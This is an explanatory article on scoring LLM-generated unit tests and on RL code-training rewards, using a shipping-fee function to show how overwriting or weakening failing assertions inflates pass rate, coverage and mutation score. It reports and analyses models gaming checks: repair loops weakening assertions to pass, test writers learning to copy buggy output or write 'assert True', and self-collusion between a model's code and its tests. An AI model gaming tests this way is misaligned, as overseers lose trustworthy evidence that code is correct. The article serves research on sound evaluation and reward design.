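Researchers usually score generated tests by running them against the current code, so a suite whose assertions match buggy output can score very well. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reviewed 16 evaluations of language models as test writers. Nearly all reported how many tests compiled or passed and how much of the code the tests ran. Five reported a mutation score, and four counted the real bugs the tests caught.

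The shop's faulty function is small enough that you can work out each score by hand. Suppose the model writes a third test, for an order of 60, and correctly expects free shipping. The table gives the scores for three versions of this suite, which make the same three calls and differ only in the fees they expect. Coverage and mutation score count only passing tests, as in the evaluation of *YATE*.

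| Expected fees for orders of 49, 50 and 60 | Tests that pass | Lines covered | Mutants detected | Does a test expose the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 (as the model wrote them) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| 5, 0, 0 (all correct under the policy) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| 5, 5, 0 (after overwriting) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | No |

The overwritten suite scores at least as well as the others on every measure, but it is the only one that can't expose the bug.

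### Pass rate

Overwriting raises the pass rate because a rewritten test passes whether or not the program's output is right. If the function charged 500 on every order, all three tests would pass after overwriting. The correct suite can pass at most two of its three tests until somebody fixes the function.

Zhao and colleagues recommend reading the pass rate as a measure of cost-effectiveness, because a high rate means that the model wasted less of its output on unusable tests. That makes sense for a tool that discards failing tests, but less for one that overwrites them, because overwriting can turn any wrong guess into a passing test with almost no effort.

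### Coverage

Line coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, doesn't depend directly on the expected value. In the test for an order of 50, `shipping_fee` returns before the assertion checks the fee, so the test runs the same lines whether it expects 0 or 5.

Overwriting can still raise coverage indirectly, as it does in the table, because a rewritten test now passes and so counts toward coverage. A failed assertion also ends the test it is in. If one test checked an order of 50 and then an order of 60, it would stop at the first assertion, before making the second call. Changing the expected value from 0 to 5 would let the test continue and reach the line that gives free shipping. In both cases coverage goes up because an assertion stopped failing, whether or not the rewritten assertion is correct.

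A test suite can also have high coverage when its assertions check very little. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* gives the example of a generated suite that ran every line and branch of a program but detected only 4% of its mutants.

With recent models, coverage may not distinguish one suite from another. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with four prompts for each of 100 benchmark classes. Among the suites that ran successfully, median line and branch coverage were both 100% for all 40 combinations of model and prompt. Coverage correlated only weakly with mutation score (0.11 for line coverage and 0.10 for branch coverage, where 1 is a perfect correlation), partly because coverage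 hardly varied. It can still vary on larger projects, as it did in YATE's ablation.

### Mutation score

The mutation score looks like a better safeguard because it does depend on the assertions. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it, and the score is the share of mutants killed. The tool makes the mutants by changing the current code. If that code is faulty, the score measures how well the tests detect departures from faulty code. Here are five mutants of the shop's function:

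| Change to the faulty function | Fees for orders of 49, 50 and 60 | Does the correct suite kill it? | Does the overwritten suite kill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` (the correct program) | 5, 0, 0 | No | Yes |
| `>` becomes `<` | 0, 5, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| `50` becomes `51` | 5, 5, 0 | No | No |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 5, 5, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 6, 6, 0 | Yes | Yes |

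The model's original suite has a mutation score of 40%, because its one passing test, for an order of 60, kills two of the five mutants. Overwriting the failing assertions doubles the score to 80%. Half of this gain reflects a real improvement, since the repaired test for 49 now catches the mutant that charges a fee of 6. The other half comes from the test for 50, which kills one more mutant, the correct program. That kill accounts for the whole difference between the overwritten suite's score and the correct suite's 60%.

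The correct suite's test of an order of 50 doesn't count toward its mutation score, because that test already fails on the unmodified function. Mutation testing has to exclude such tests. Otherwise, a test expecting the model's wrong fee of 4 for an order of 49 would "kill" all five mutants, because none charges 4. But excluding failing tests also excludes the ones that expose a bug, so Zhao and colleagues consider mutation analysis "not applicable" when the code may already be faulty. Overwriting the failing assertions hides this problem because every test then passes, and the mutation tool runs normally and returns a high score.

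For a given set of inputs, asserting the program's exact output gives the highest possible mutation score. Let *P* be the current program, *x* a test's input and *m* a mutant. An assertion about the returned value can pass only if it accepts *P*(*x*), so it can kill *m* only if *m*(*x*) ≠ *P*(*x*). An assertion that the result equals *P*(*x*) rejects every other value, so it kills every mutant that any passing assertion about that result could kill. This holds whether the program is right or wrong, because the argument doesn't depend on the specification.

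The correct program can realistically be among the mutants. PITest, a mutation tool for Java, has a standard rule that replaces `<` with `<=`, and boundary mistakes are common. If a bug takes several edits to fix, the mutants usually won't include the fix. A test that enforces such a bug then gets no credit for killing the correct program, but it still gets credit for every mutant that changes the incorrect output it asserts.

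Some tools use mutation score as a target. MutGen, the tool in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, gives the model a list of surviving mutants and prompts it to write tests that kill them. It reached mutation scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two collections of benchmark programs, one of which consists of LeetCode problems with known solutions. MutGen also copies output into failing assertions, which is safe when the program is a known solution, but it would use the same process to raise the score on a first draft. MockMill, the tool in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information*, repairs tests on the assumption that the code is right, then uses mutation analysis to evaluate how well they detect faults.

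### Do the scores predict how many real bugs a suite catches?

Two older studies, which used mostly handwritten tests, found that coverage and mutation score are poor indicators of a test suite's effectiveness when the suites being compared have the same number of tests. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with tests from 11 language models, two of which they ran both with and without reasoning. The models wrote tests for 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, once from the fixed version of each method and once from the buggy version. This produced 8,268 suites with about 101,000 tests in total. A suite counted as catching a bug if it contained at least one fault-revealing test.

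When the models worked from fixed code, coverage and mutation score ranked them fairly well by the share of bugs they caught. Across the 13 model settings, that share had a correlation of 0.86 with both average branch coverage and average mutation score. With ten tests per suite, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.83. Statement coverage had a weaker correlation, 0.62 without a limit on suite size.

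Within each model, however, Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations in many random samples of 100 suites, typically below 0.2 for coverage. The strong correlations across models also rest on just 13 data points. They may arise because better models write both more thorough tests and more accurate assertions, rather than because higher coverage makes a suite catch more bugs. Adding an overwriting step to a tool doesn't change the model it uses, so if the mutation score rises, the strong correlations across models are little evidence that the tool now catches more bugs.

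When the models worked from buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with the number of bugs caught, even across models. Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate a mutation score here, for the reason given above. They illustrate the problem with a text comparison method that should treat "abc" as equal to a `StringBuilder`, another Java text type, containing "abc". The buggy version returns false because the types differ. Given the fixed version, a model asserted that the result is true. Given the buggy version, the same model asserted that it is false, so this test also runs the comparison but enforces the bug.

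The study didn't include overwriting, which would have cut the number of bugs caught to zero whatever the coverage.

### Assertions that become too weak

A model that is free to rewrite a failing assertion can copy the program's output into it or make the assertion less demanding. Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) argue in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* that repeated repair pushes models towards assertions that are easier to satisfy and worse at detecting faults.

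In one example, a test adds a connection to a connection manager. The model first asserts that the pool named "default" contains exactly 1 connection, and the test fails. It then asserts that the count is greater than 0, which also fails. Its third attempt asserts that the connection manager is not null, which passes. But the test would already have crashed when adding the connection if the manager were null, so the final assertion checks nothing new.

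The model expected the right number of connections but named the wrong pool. The test stores the correct pool's name in `poolKey`, and an assertion that this pool contains 1 connection passes. Overwriting the expected value would also have been wrong, because it would have recorded the exact count for the "default" pool, presumably 0. Liang and colleagues argue that repairing a test's setup and revising its oracle need different evidence, and a wrong count in the failure message doesn't show whether the setup or the oracle is at fault.

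Hayet, Scott and d'Amorim, in *CHATASSERT*, describe the tool that produced these three assertions. ChatAssert starts from a test whose assertion is missing. It gives the model summaries of the code that the test calls, along with similar tests if it finds any, and then runs this loop:

```
until enough assertions pass or the queries run out:
    repeat up to a set limit:
        ask the model for an assertion
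        if it does not compile:
            try to fill in missing names
        if it still does not compile:
            add the compiler's error to the prompt and try again
        run the test
        if it passes:
            keep the assertion and leave the inner loop
        otherwise:
            add the failure message to the prompt
```

A failure message such as "expected x but observed y" might be followed by a request to fix the assertion. Hayet and colleagues say that this step assumes the program has no bugs. They reason that developers expect the tests they write to pass and that failure messages contain a lot of useful information.

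In ChatAssert's own evaluation, repair based on test failures improved the results. On 500 tests from open-source Java projects, the tool's first answer matched the developer's assertion 45% of the time, compared with 35% when this repair was switched off. One of these tests flattens two sets, {a, b} and {b, c, d}, into a single collection. The developer expected 5 items, counting "b" twice, and ChatAssert found the 5 only when it could see the result of a failed run. Since the developers' assertions pass on the existing code, changing an assertion to fit the program's behaviour will often bring it closer to what the developer wrote.

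Li and colleagues ran ChatAssert on the same 500 tasks with newer models and compared it with a single prompt that allowed no repair.

| Measure | Qwen3-Coder-30B, single prompt | Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert | GPT-5-mini, single prompt | GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 55.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |
| Tests that ran normally but failed | 23.4% | 0.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
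| Mutant-killing score, all valid tasks | 50.8% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 61.6% |
| Mutant-killing score, shared tasks | 92.8% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 86.3% |

The mutant-killing score compares each generated assertion with the developer's. For one task, it is

(mutants the generated assertion kills, among those the developer's test was run against) / (mutants the developer's assertion kills).

Li and colleagues average the mutation score over the 362 tasks where mutation testing worked and the developer's assertion killed at least one mutant. A generated assertion that fails on the original code scores zero. The score for shared tasks includes only tasks where every method compared produced a passing assertion, which leaves 152 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 183 for GPT-5-mini.

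ChatAssert has a higher mutation score over all valid tasks because fewer of its assertions fail and score zero. On the shared tasks, which exclude failures, it scores lower because its assertions kill fewer mutants. So ChatAssert produces more usable assertions, but they are weaker on average. The overall mutation score doesn't show this weakness because the higher pass rate more than offsets it.

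The drop of about five points is larger than it looks because some mutants crash the test before it reaches the assertion. Even `assertTrue(true)`, which can never fail, gets a mutation score of about 40% on the shared tasks for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 42% for GPT-5-mini. With that score subtracted, ChatAssert's assertions contributed about a tenth less than those from the single prompt.

The comparison doesn't prove that repair caused the drop, because ChatAssert also gives the model different information at the start. Li and colleagues also report that assertions that first passed in later rounds of repair killed fewer mutants than those that passed early. This fits their explanation, but the later rounds also contain the tasks that the model had already failed, which may be harder.

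Other research confirms that weakening happens but suggests it can be rare. In the system described in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, a check that required exactly 5 was replaced with one that accepted any number except zero. In *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-5.4, repair tests that real code changes had broken. They checked a sample of 382 repairs by hand and with GPT-5.4 as a judge. The two verdicts agreed on 375 repairs, of which only seven (1.9%) weakened the oracle.

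Chen and colleagues' models had an easier task than ChatAssert's. They started from a developer's assertion, and in most set-ups they were also given the code change, so changing the expected value was often justified. The judge compared each repair with the developer's repair, but only to check for weakening. An exact but wrong value copied from the program wouldn't necessarily count as weakening, so we can't infer much about overwriting from the 1.9%.

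### Precise but wrong, or true but uninformative

The shop's order of 50 shows how differently overwriting and weakening affect a correct assertion.

| Assertion | Correct under the policy? | On the faulty code | After the fix | Mutants it kills alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fee == 0` (original) | Yes | Fails | Passes | Excluded, because it fails |
| `fee == 5` (overwritten) | No | Passes | Fails | 2 of 5 |
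| `fee >= 0` (weakened) | Yes | Passes | Passes | 0 of 5 |

Overwriting produces a fault-enforcing test, whose assertion is precise but wrong. If the model weakens the assertion instead, it stays true but checks almost nothing, and the result is a weak test. Both changes raise the pass rate, and coverage doesn't reflect the damage from either. The mutation score does fall when assertions are weakened. If a model had replaced both failing assertions in the three-test suite with `fee >= 0`, the suite would kill two mutants out of five, compared with four after overwriting. A team that watches its mutation score would therefore have some protection against weakened assertions, but it would also have an incentive to overwrite failing assertions instead.

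A less exact assertion isn't always worse. Java may print an object as its type followed by an identifier that changes from run to run, so Li and colleagues instruct their models to avoid these values and check stable properties such as the size of a collection.

Their own tool, DCAware, avoids weakening assertions by not repairing them. The model first reads a condensed version of the relevant code and chooses which values to inspect. A debugger reads those values from the running program, and the model then writes the assertion in one attempt. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, 80.8% of DCAware's assertions passed, and it scored 93.7% on the shared tasks. With GPT-5-mini, 88.2% passed, and it scored 92.8%. With both models, DCAware beat ChatAssert and the single prompt on both measures.

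Li and colleagues treat the current version of each program as correct and leave code with existing bugs to future work, so their scores don't measure whether an assertion would expose an existing bug. DCAware could even make such bugs harder to expose. A model that queried the debugger for the shop's fee on an order of 50 would get the wrong value, 5, before writing any assertions, and could put it into the first one.

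## Does a reward computed from rewritten tests still measure correctness?

Developers can train a language model to program by reinforcement learning, using test results as the reward. For each task, the model writes several programs, and the training system runs the tests on all of them. It then adjusts the model to write more programs like those that passed and fewer like those that failed. Nobody reads the tests during training, so the model learns whatever behaviour the expected values favour. If a tool has overwritten those values, the reward may still measure correctness, measure nothing or favour a bug, depending on which program's output the tool recorded.

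### Counting the tests a program passes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, present CURE, a method for training one model to write both programs and tests. They score a program by the number of generated tests it passes. If B(*s*, *l*) is 1 when program *s* passes test *l* and 0 when it fails, the score on *m* tests is

R(*s*) = B(*s*, 1) + B(*s*, 2) + … + B(*s*, *m*).

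They judge this score by its "reward precision", the probability that a correct program gets a higher score than a wrong one:

reward precision = P(R(*s*₁) > R(*s*₂), given that *s*₁ is correct and *s*₂ is wrong).

Reward validity is whether a higher reward means that the program meets its specification better. Reward precision captures the most important part of this, but it doesn't cover the ranking of two wrong programs, one of which may be much closer to correct.

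Suppose a model writes three programs for the shop's policy. One is correct, one has the familiar `>` where it needs `>=`, and one charges 5 on every order. For orders of 49, 50 and 60, the correct program returns 5, 0 and 0, while the `>` program returns 5, 5 and 0. The table shows how many of three tests each program passes, depending on where the expected fees come from.

| Source of the expected fees | Expected fees | Correct program | `>` program | Program that always charges 5 |
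|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's policy | 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Each program's own output | Different for each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The `>` program | 5, 5, 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The program that always charges 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The most common output | 5, 5, 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A correct reference solution | 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### Whose output the tool records

If a tool rewrites the tests separately for each program it scores, every program passes every test. Even a crashing program passes if the tool also records exceptions, as YATE does. A correct program then never outscores a wrong one, so the reward precision is zero and the reward contains no information about correctness.

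Training then stalls, because the usual algorithms compare the programs for a task with one another and learn nothing from a tie. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in a system that learns from its own programs and tests. Before training, it runs a batch of programs against a batch of tests for each task and records the results in a matrix of ones and zeros. It keeps the task only if the matrix has a rank of at least 2, which requires at least two programs to pass different sets of tests. This filter would catch tests rewritten for each program, but not tests rewritten to fit one faulty program. In the shop example, tests fitted to the `>` program separate the three programs but put them in the wrong order.

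Rewritten tests can rank a faulty program above a correct one if a tool fits them to one draft solution and developers then use them to score other programs. Suppose there are *m* tests and the draft's bug changes the output in *k* of them. Once the tool rewrites the assertions to match the draft's output, the draft passes all *m* tests. A correct program passes only *m* − *k*, because the other *k* tests now require the wrong output. The faulty draft therefore outscores every correct program whenever *k* is at least 1.

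The rest of the ranking may still be correct. A program with an unrelated bug fails the same *k* tests as the correct program, plus any that trigger its own bug, so it usually still scores lower. The exceptions are programs that share some of the draft's wrong answers. In the shop example, the program that always charges 5 gives the same answer as the `>` program for an order of 50, which raises its score to match the correct program's.

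Some systems record the most common output among many programs instead of relying on one. This works when more programs return the right output than any particular wrong one. Two correct programs out of eight are enough if the other six all return different wrong outputs, but if three of those six return the same wrong output, the recorded output is wrong. In the table, the most common outputs match those of the `>` program, because two of the three programs overcharge an order of 50.

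In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs that return the most common output are wrong. Their system has a model invent inputs for a programming problem, without expected outputs, and runs 16 of the model's programs on them. A program's reward is the share of inputs on which it returns the most common output. They checked the programs against hidden tests from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. Among programs that returned the most common output on every input, 44.2% were wrong with Qwen3-4B and 51.9% with the larger Qwen3-8B.

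Agreement still carries some information, since only about a quarter of the programs from either model were correct. Disagreement is more reliable. Of the programs that matched the most common output on at most half of the inputs, more than 91% were wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore use the reward mainly as a penalty. Their method ignores the half of the programs with the highest agreement and makes the model less likely to write programs like the rest. This raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on a single attempt from 26.0% to 36.7%. Rewarding agreement in the ordinary way raised it only to 27.8%, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9%.

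The rule for choosing the consensus can also get worse as training changes the programs. Fan and colleagues compared several fixed rules and found that the share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose. Recalibrating one of the rules before each training step, using ten problems with known answers, kept this share lower.

The safest option is to record the output of a trusted reference solution. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from CURE, does this when a model's test has a wrong expected value, running the reference on the test's input and substituting its return value. The edit is the same as in assertion overwriting, but the new value comes from the reference instead of the program being scored, so a correct program keeps its full score and a faulty one still fails.

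This reward measures correctness only to the extent that the reference is correct and the task requires the behaviour the tests record. Liang and colleagues give the example of sorting items with equal keys. The task may allow either order, but a test whose expected output is copied from the reference would require the order that the reference happened to return. A correct program that returns the other order would fail, even if the reference has no bug.

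### What a reversed reward does in training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, doesn't use raw rewards directly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the procedure in four steps. The model writes a group of programs for one task, the system gives each a reward, it compares each reward with the rest of the group, and it updates the model. The comparison produces a normalised advantage for each program:

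advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the program more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the shop. Two are correct and six have the `>` bug. The reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. With tests fitted to the bug, the six faulty programs earn 1 and the correct ones earn 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433, which gives

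- (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 for each faulty program;
- (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73 for each correct program.

With the right expected values, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is again 0.433. The signs switch, so the faulty programs get −0.58 and the correct ones get +1.73.

Each correct program has an advantage of larger magnitude than each incorrect one because correct programs are rarer in this group. This helps the model learn from a rare success when the tests are right, but increases the penalty for it when the tests have been overwritten. If only one of the eight programs were correct, its advantage under the overwritten tests would be −2.65.

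Giving partial credit for each test passed doesn't necessarily help. If only one of 100 tests exercises the bug, the faulty programs score 100 and the correct ones 99. That difference is small, but the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which is just as small, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73.

Partial credit does help when the group also contains much worse programs. Replace one of the six faulty programs with one that fails all 100 tests:

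| Program | Number in the group | Advantage, all-or-nothing reward | Advantage, number of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the bug that the tests expect | 5 | +0.77 | +0.39 |
| Correct | 2 | −1.29 | +0.36 |
| Fails every test | 1 | −1.29 | −2.65 |

With partial credit, the update now favours the correct programs almost as much as the faulty ones. If the reward is all-or-nothing, a correct program gets the same update as one that fails every test.

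Rad and colleagues analyse what happens when training repeats such updates. They summarise an all-or-nothing reward by a number J, which is the share of correct programs that earn the reward minus the share of wrong programs that earn it. In their simplified model of GRPO, the probability *p* that the model writes a wrong program changes over time as

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (J / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²,

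where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong programs become rarer. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong programs take over.

With the right expected values, J is 1 for the eight shipping programs. Rewriting the tests for each program separately makes it 1 − 1 = 0, and fitting them to the shared bug makes it 0 − 1 = −1. At any *p*, tests fitted to the bug would therefore spread it exactly as fast as the right tests would remove it. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

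### Do the errors average out?

Models can learn from unreliable rewards if the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and sometimes flipped every test result for a group of programs. This exactly reverses the group's advantages, as the tests fitted to the `>` bug do. When 20% of groups had flipped results, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within one percentage point of the score with correct rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially. The true losses could be somewhat larger, because the researchers did only a few training runs at each level.

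Training can tolerate this noise because, if a flip happens with probability *q*, the expected advantage is (1 − 2*q*) times the correct one, so the average update still points in the right direction as long as *q* is below one half. But Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time the training returned to a task. Over ten visits to a task with 20% noise, about eight updates would favour the correct programs. An overwritten test expects the same wrong fee on all ten visits, so the errors it causes don't average out.

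In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested checker errors that follow a pattern. They trained two models on sums with decimals and changed the checker so that it accepted certain wrong answers. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the checker accepted answers that were wrong but close, the models stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing Python-like code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

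The word "Certainly" did less damage in the same experiment. The models learned to put it at the start of mostly correct working, and their accuracy levelled off without collapsing. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a collapse can occur when the rewarded behaviour is easy to learn and conflicts with answering correctly. The overwritten test for an order of 50 has this conflict because no program can both pass it and follow the policy. But overwritten tests enforce a different bug for each task, whereas "python" worked on every sum, so the damage may spread less widely unless the model makes the same kind of mistake, such as a boundary error, on many tasks.

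A study of real test errors is more reassuring. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) in some runs and about a hundred generated tests per task in others. The original tests repeatedly rewarded programs that the larger suite rejected, and an audit confirmed that nearly half of these programs were wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the runs with the larger suite ended only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks. The study ruled out an average advantage of more than 0.75 points at 95% confidence.

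The persistent errors in that experiment came from tests that checked too little. A weak test rewards a wrong program without penalising a correct one, so J falls but normally stays above zero. A fault-enforcing test rewards the wrong program and also penalises the correct one. Zhang's result is therefore a good reason not to assume that every lasting error ruins training, but it doesn't cover a reward that is higher for a wrong program than for a correct one. None of these experiments trained a model on overwritten tests, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

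### What the test writer learns

Some systems also train the model that writes the tests, which creates a separate incentive to fit tests to the code. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for each test that passes on the current program and 0 for each that fails. The surest strategy is to copy the program's output or assert nothing. For an order of 50 in the shop's faulty function, `fee == 5` and `assert True` both get 1, while the correct `fee == 0` gets 0. Training would teach the model to write the assertions that an overwriting tool produces, even if no such tool is used.

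The incentive may be strongest when one model writes both the program and the tests. If the model can see its own program while writing the tests, it can make them trivial and collect the reward for passing them, which *Code-A1* calls self-collusion. *Code-A1* instead uses two models with opposing rewards, so the test writer gains when the program fails.

Penalising empty tests solves only part of the problem. In ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues start with a term that rewards a test for passing on a program from the consensus group. Because `assert True` would earn this too, they add a reward for failing on mutants of the same program:

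reward = (1 if the test passes on the chosen program) + λ × (share of the program's mutants that fail the test).

The weight λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, and a test that doesn't run loses a point. In the version with ten labelled problems, removing the extra term lowered average coding performance from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above the model's 34.7% before training.

But the mutants come from the chosen program, so the term can't correct a bug in that program. CURE's reward for a test instead uses programs already sorted into correct and wrong. If every correct program passes the test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes it.

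The table applies both rewards to an order of 50. For ZeroCoder, the chosen program is the faulty function, and the mutants are the five from the discussion of mutation scores. For CURE, two programs are correct and six have the `>` bug.

| Assertion | Reward for passing on the faulty function | ZeroCoder, λ = 1 | ZeroCoder, λ = 1.5 | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fee == 0` (correct) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | +6 |
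| `fee == 5` (copied) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −6 |
| `fee == 4` (wrong for every program) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| `assert True` | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

ZeroCoder's mutation term raises the reward for the copied output above that for the empty assertion, but the copied output also scores higher than the correct assertion. CURE's reward gives the correct assertion the highest score and the copied output the lowest, because it uses trusted tests to determine which programs are right. As Liang and colleagues point out, CURE still depends on such tests in its main training setting, even though it needs no reference program.

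Rewarding agreement with the specification would also change the incentive, because under the shop's policy `fee == 0` would earn the reward and `fee == 5` would not. But this reward alone would not penalise `assert True`, which checks nothing and so can't contradict the policy. A reward for failing known-wrong programs would discourage `assert True`, but alone it would make `assert False` optimal, since every program fails it. A test writer's reward therefore needs one term for accepting correct behaviour and another for rejecting wrong behaviour, and neither should use the output of the program under test as the expected answer.

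Code-A1 rewards its test writer for validity, which the reference solution determines, and adds a bonus for exposing failures. When the researchers rewarded only validity, the test writer drifted towards trivial tests. When they rewarded only exposing failures, training became unstable, and a combined measure of test accuracy and mutant detection fell to 3.94, compared with 7.14 when the two terms had equal weight.

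### Do wrong tests usually favour wrong programs?

Wang and colleagues, who developed CURE, argue that counting passed tests usually works even if some tests are wrong, because a wrong test rarely favours a wrong program. For example, the model's original tests for the shop expected fees of 4, 0 and 0 for orders of 49, 50 and 60. No program returns 4, so they all fail the first test. The correct program scores 2, the `>` program scores 1, and the program that always charges 5 scores 0. That ranking is right even though the first test wrongly fails the correct program. If a tool then fits the tests to the `>` program, it corrects the 4 to 5 but also changes the expected fee for the order of 50 from 0 to 5, so the `>` program outscores the correct one.

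CURE's analysis makes the condition exact. Let *u* be the probability that a generated test is correct, *a* the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The analysis assumes that tests are independent, that correct programs pass every correct test and that they fail every wrong one. The average lead of a correct program over a wrong one, per test, is then

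μ = *u*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *u*)*b*.

If μ is positive, the reward precision with *m* tests is at least 1 − e^(−μ²*m*/8), so it approaches 1 as *m* grows. If μ is negative, the precision approaches 0 as *m* grows.

When errors are scattered, *b* is small, because a wrong program passes a wrong test only if it returns the same wrong output the test expects. In one of CURE's experiments, *a* was 36.5% and *b* was 9.1%. With those values, μ is positive whenever more than about 13% of the tests are correct, so counting passed tests would favour wrong programs only if scattered mistakes made more than about 87% of the tests wrong.

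When the expected values are copied from a program's output, that program passes every test, whether the test is right or wrong, so *a* and *b* are both 1. The formula then gives μ = −(1 − *u*), which is −*k*/*m* if *k* of the *m* tests contain the copied error. The lead is negative however accurate the other tests are. Adding more tests of the same kind would average out scattered errors, but with copied errors it makes the reversal more certain.

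CURE's results support the argument for using tests that haven't been rewritten to match a program's output. Wang and colleagues used tests from a trained test generator as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model and got improvements comparable to those from trusted tests. The argument is weaker for an all-or-nothing reward, because a single wrong expected value can make every correct program earn 0. With the shop's original tests, all three programs would earn 0, and the model would learn nothing from the task.

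Fan and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, using tests written by the untrained model. Average coding performance fell from 34.7% to 31.1%. They attribute the fall to tests that couldn't distinguish correct programs from plausible wrong ones, although wrong expected values may have contributed.

Even without copying, errors aren't always scattered. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous tasks and tasks with only two possible answers as exceptions. If a program can return only "yes" or "no", any wrong expected value matches every program that is wrong on that input. The shop's policy is nearly a two-answer task because it allows only two fees. A model that misreads "50 or more" as "more than 50" could write the `>` program and independently write a test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of 50.

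## Where do the expected values in code-training pipelines come from?

When a test's expected values come from a faulty program, training can reward wrong code and penalize correct code. The risk in a pipeline therefore depends on whether the program whose output it records is correct. Some published pipelines record output only from solutions that a programming contest accepted. Others record the output of whatever code a repository contains, or the answer that most of the model's own programs return.

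### Outputs from accepted solutions

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, train models to write programs that are fast as well as correct. They begin with about 12,275 contest problems, each with solutions that people submitted and a label for whether each one is correct. The original tests are too small to separate fast programs from slow ones, and they let some wrong programs pass, so a language model generates more. It writes only the inputs, and human solutions supply the outputs:

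```
ask the model for a program that generates inputs
run that program to get 15 inputs
run up to 10 accepted solutions on the inputs
if no two solutions return the same 15 outputs:
    reject the inputs
otherwise:
    record the shared outputs as the expected values
```

About 73% of the attempts to generate correctness tests succeeded and produced 430,215 new tests. Agreement between two solutions isn't much protection by itself, because two programmers can easily make the same boundary mistake. A later, much stricter filter runs the accepted solutions on the new tests, discards tests that too many of them fail, and keeps a problem only if at least 75% of its accepted solutions pass every remaining test. A wrong expected value can therefore survive only if at least three quarters of the accepted solutions return it.

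Suppose the shop's policy were a contest problem whose original tests never included an order of exactly 50. Some accepted solutions would probably contain the `>` mistake. If a tenth of the accepted solutions had it, the expected fee in the new test for 50 would be 0, and the filter would remove the faulty solutions from the trusted pool. If nine tenths had it, the expected fee would be 5, and the filter would remove the correct solutions. With a more even split, the filter would discard the test or the whole problem.

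Discarding has a drawback, because a disagreement doesn't always mean that the recorded output is wrong. The new input may break the problem's rules, an accepted solution may have a bug that went undetected in the contest, or the problem may allow several right answers. Chambon and colleagues warn that strict filtering can leave mostly easy problems. Their own filter reduced 3,928 problems to 3,061.

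They also measured the new tests before filtering, on a sample of 257 problems. The share of known-wrong solutions that passed every test fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of accepted solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. Some accepted solutions may have failed because a test was wrong, and others because a good test exposed a real bug, so the ten-point drop isn't an error rate for the recorded outputs.

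### Errors in an existing dataset

Chambon and colleagues rebuilt the tests partly because others had found serious errors in the original dataset. They cite a 2025 audit by the CodeContests+ project, which found that only 67.1% of the tests made by mutation had valid inputs, and that the tests for more than 4,000 problems rejected nearly every correct submission.

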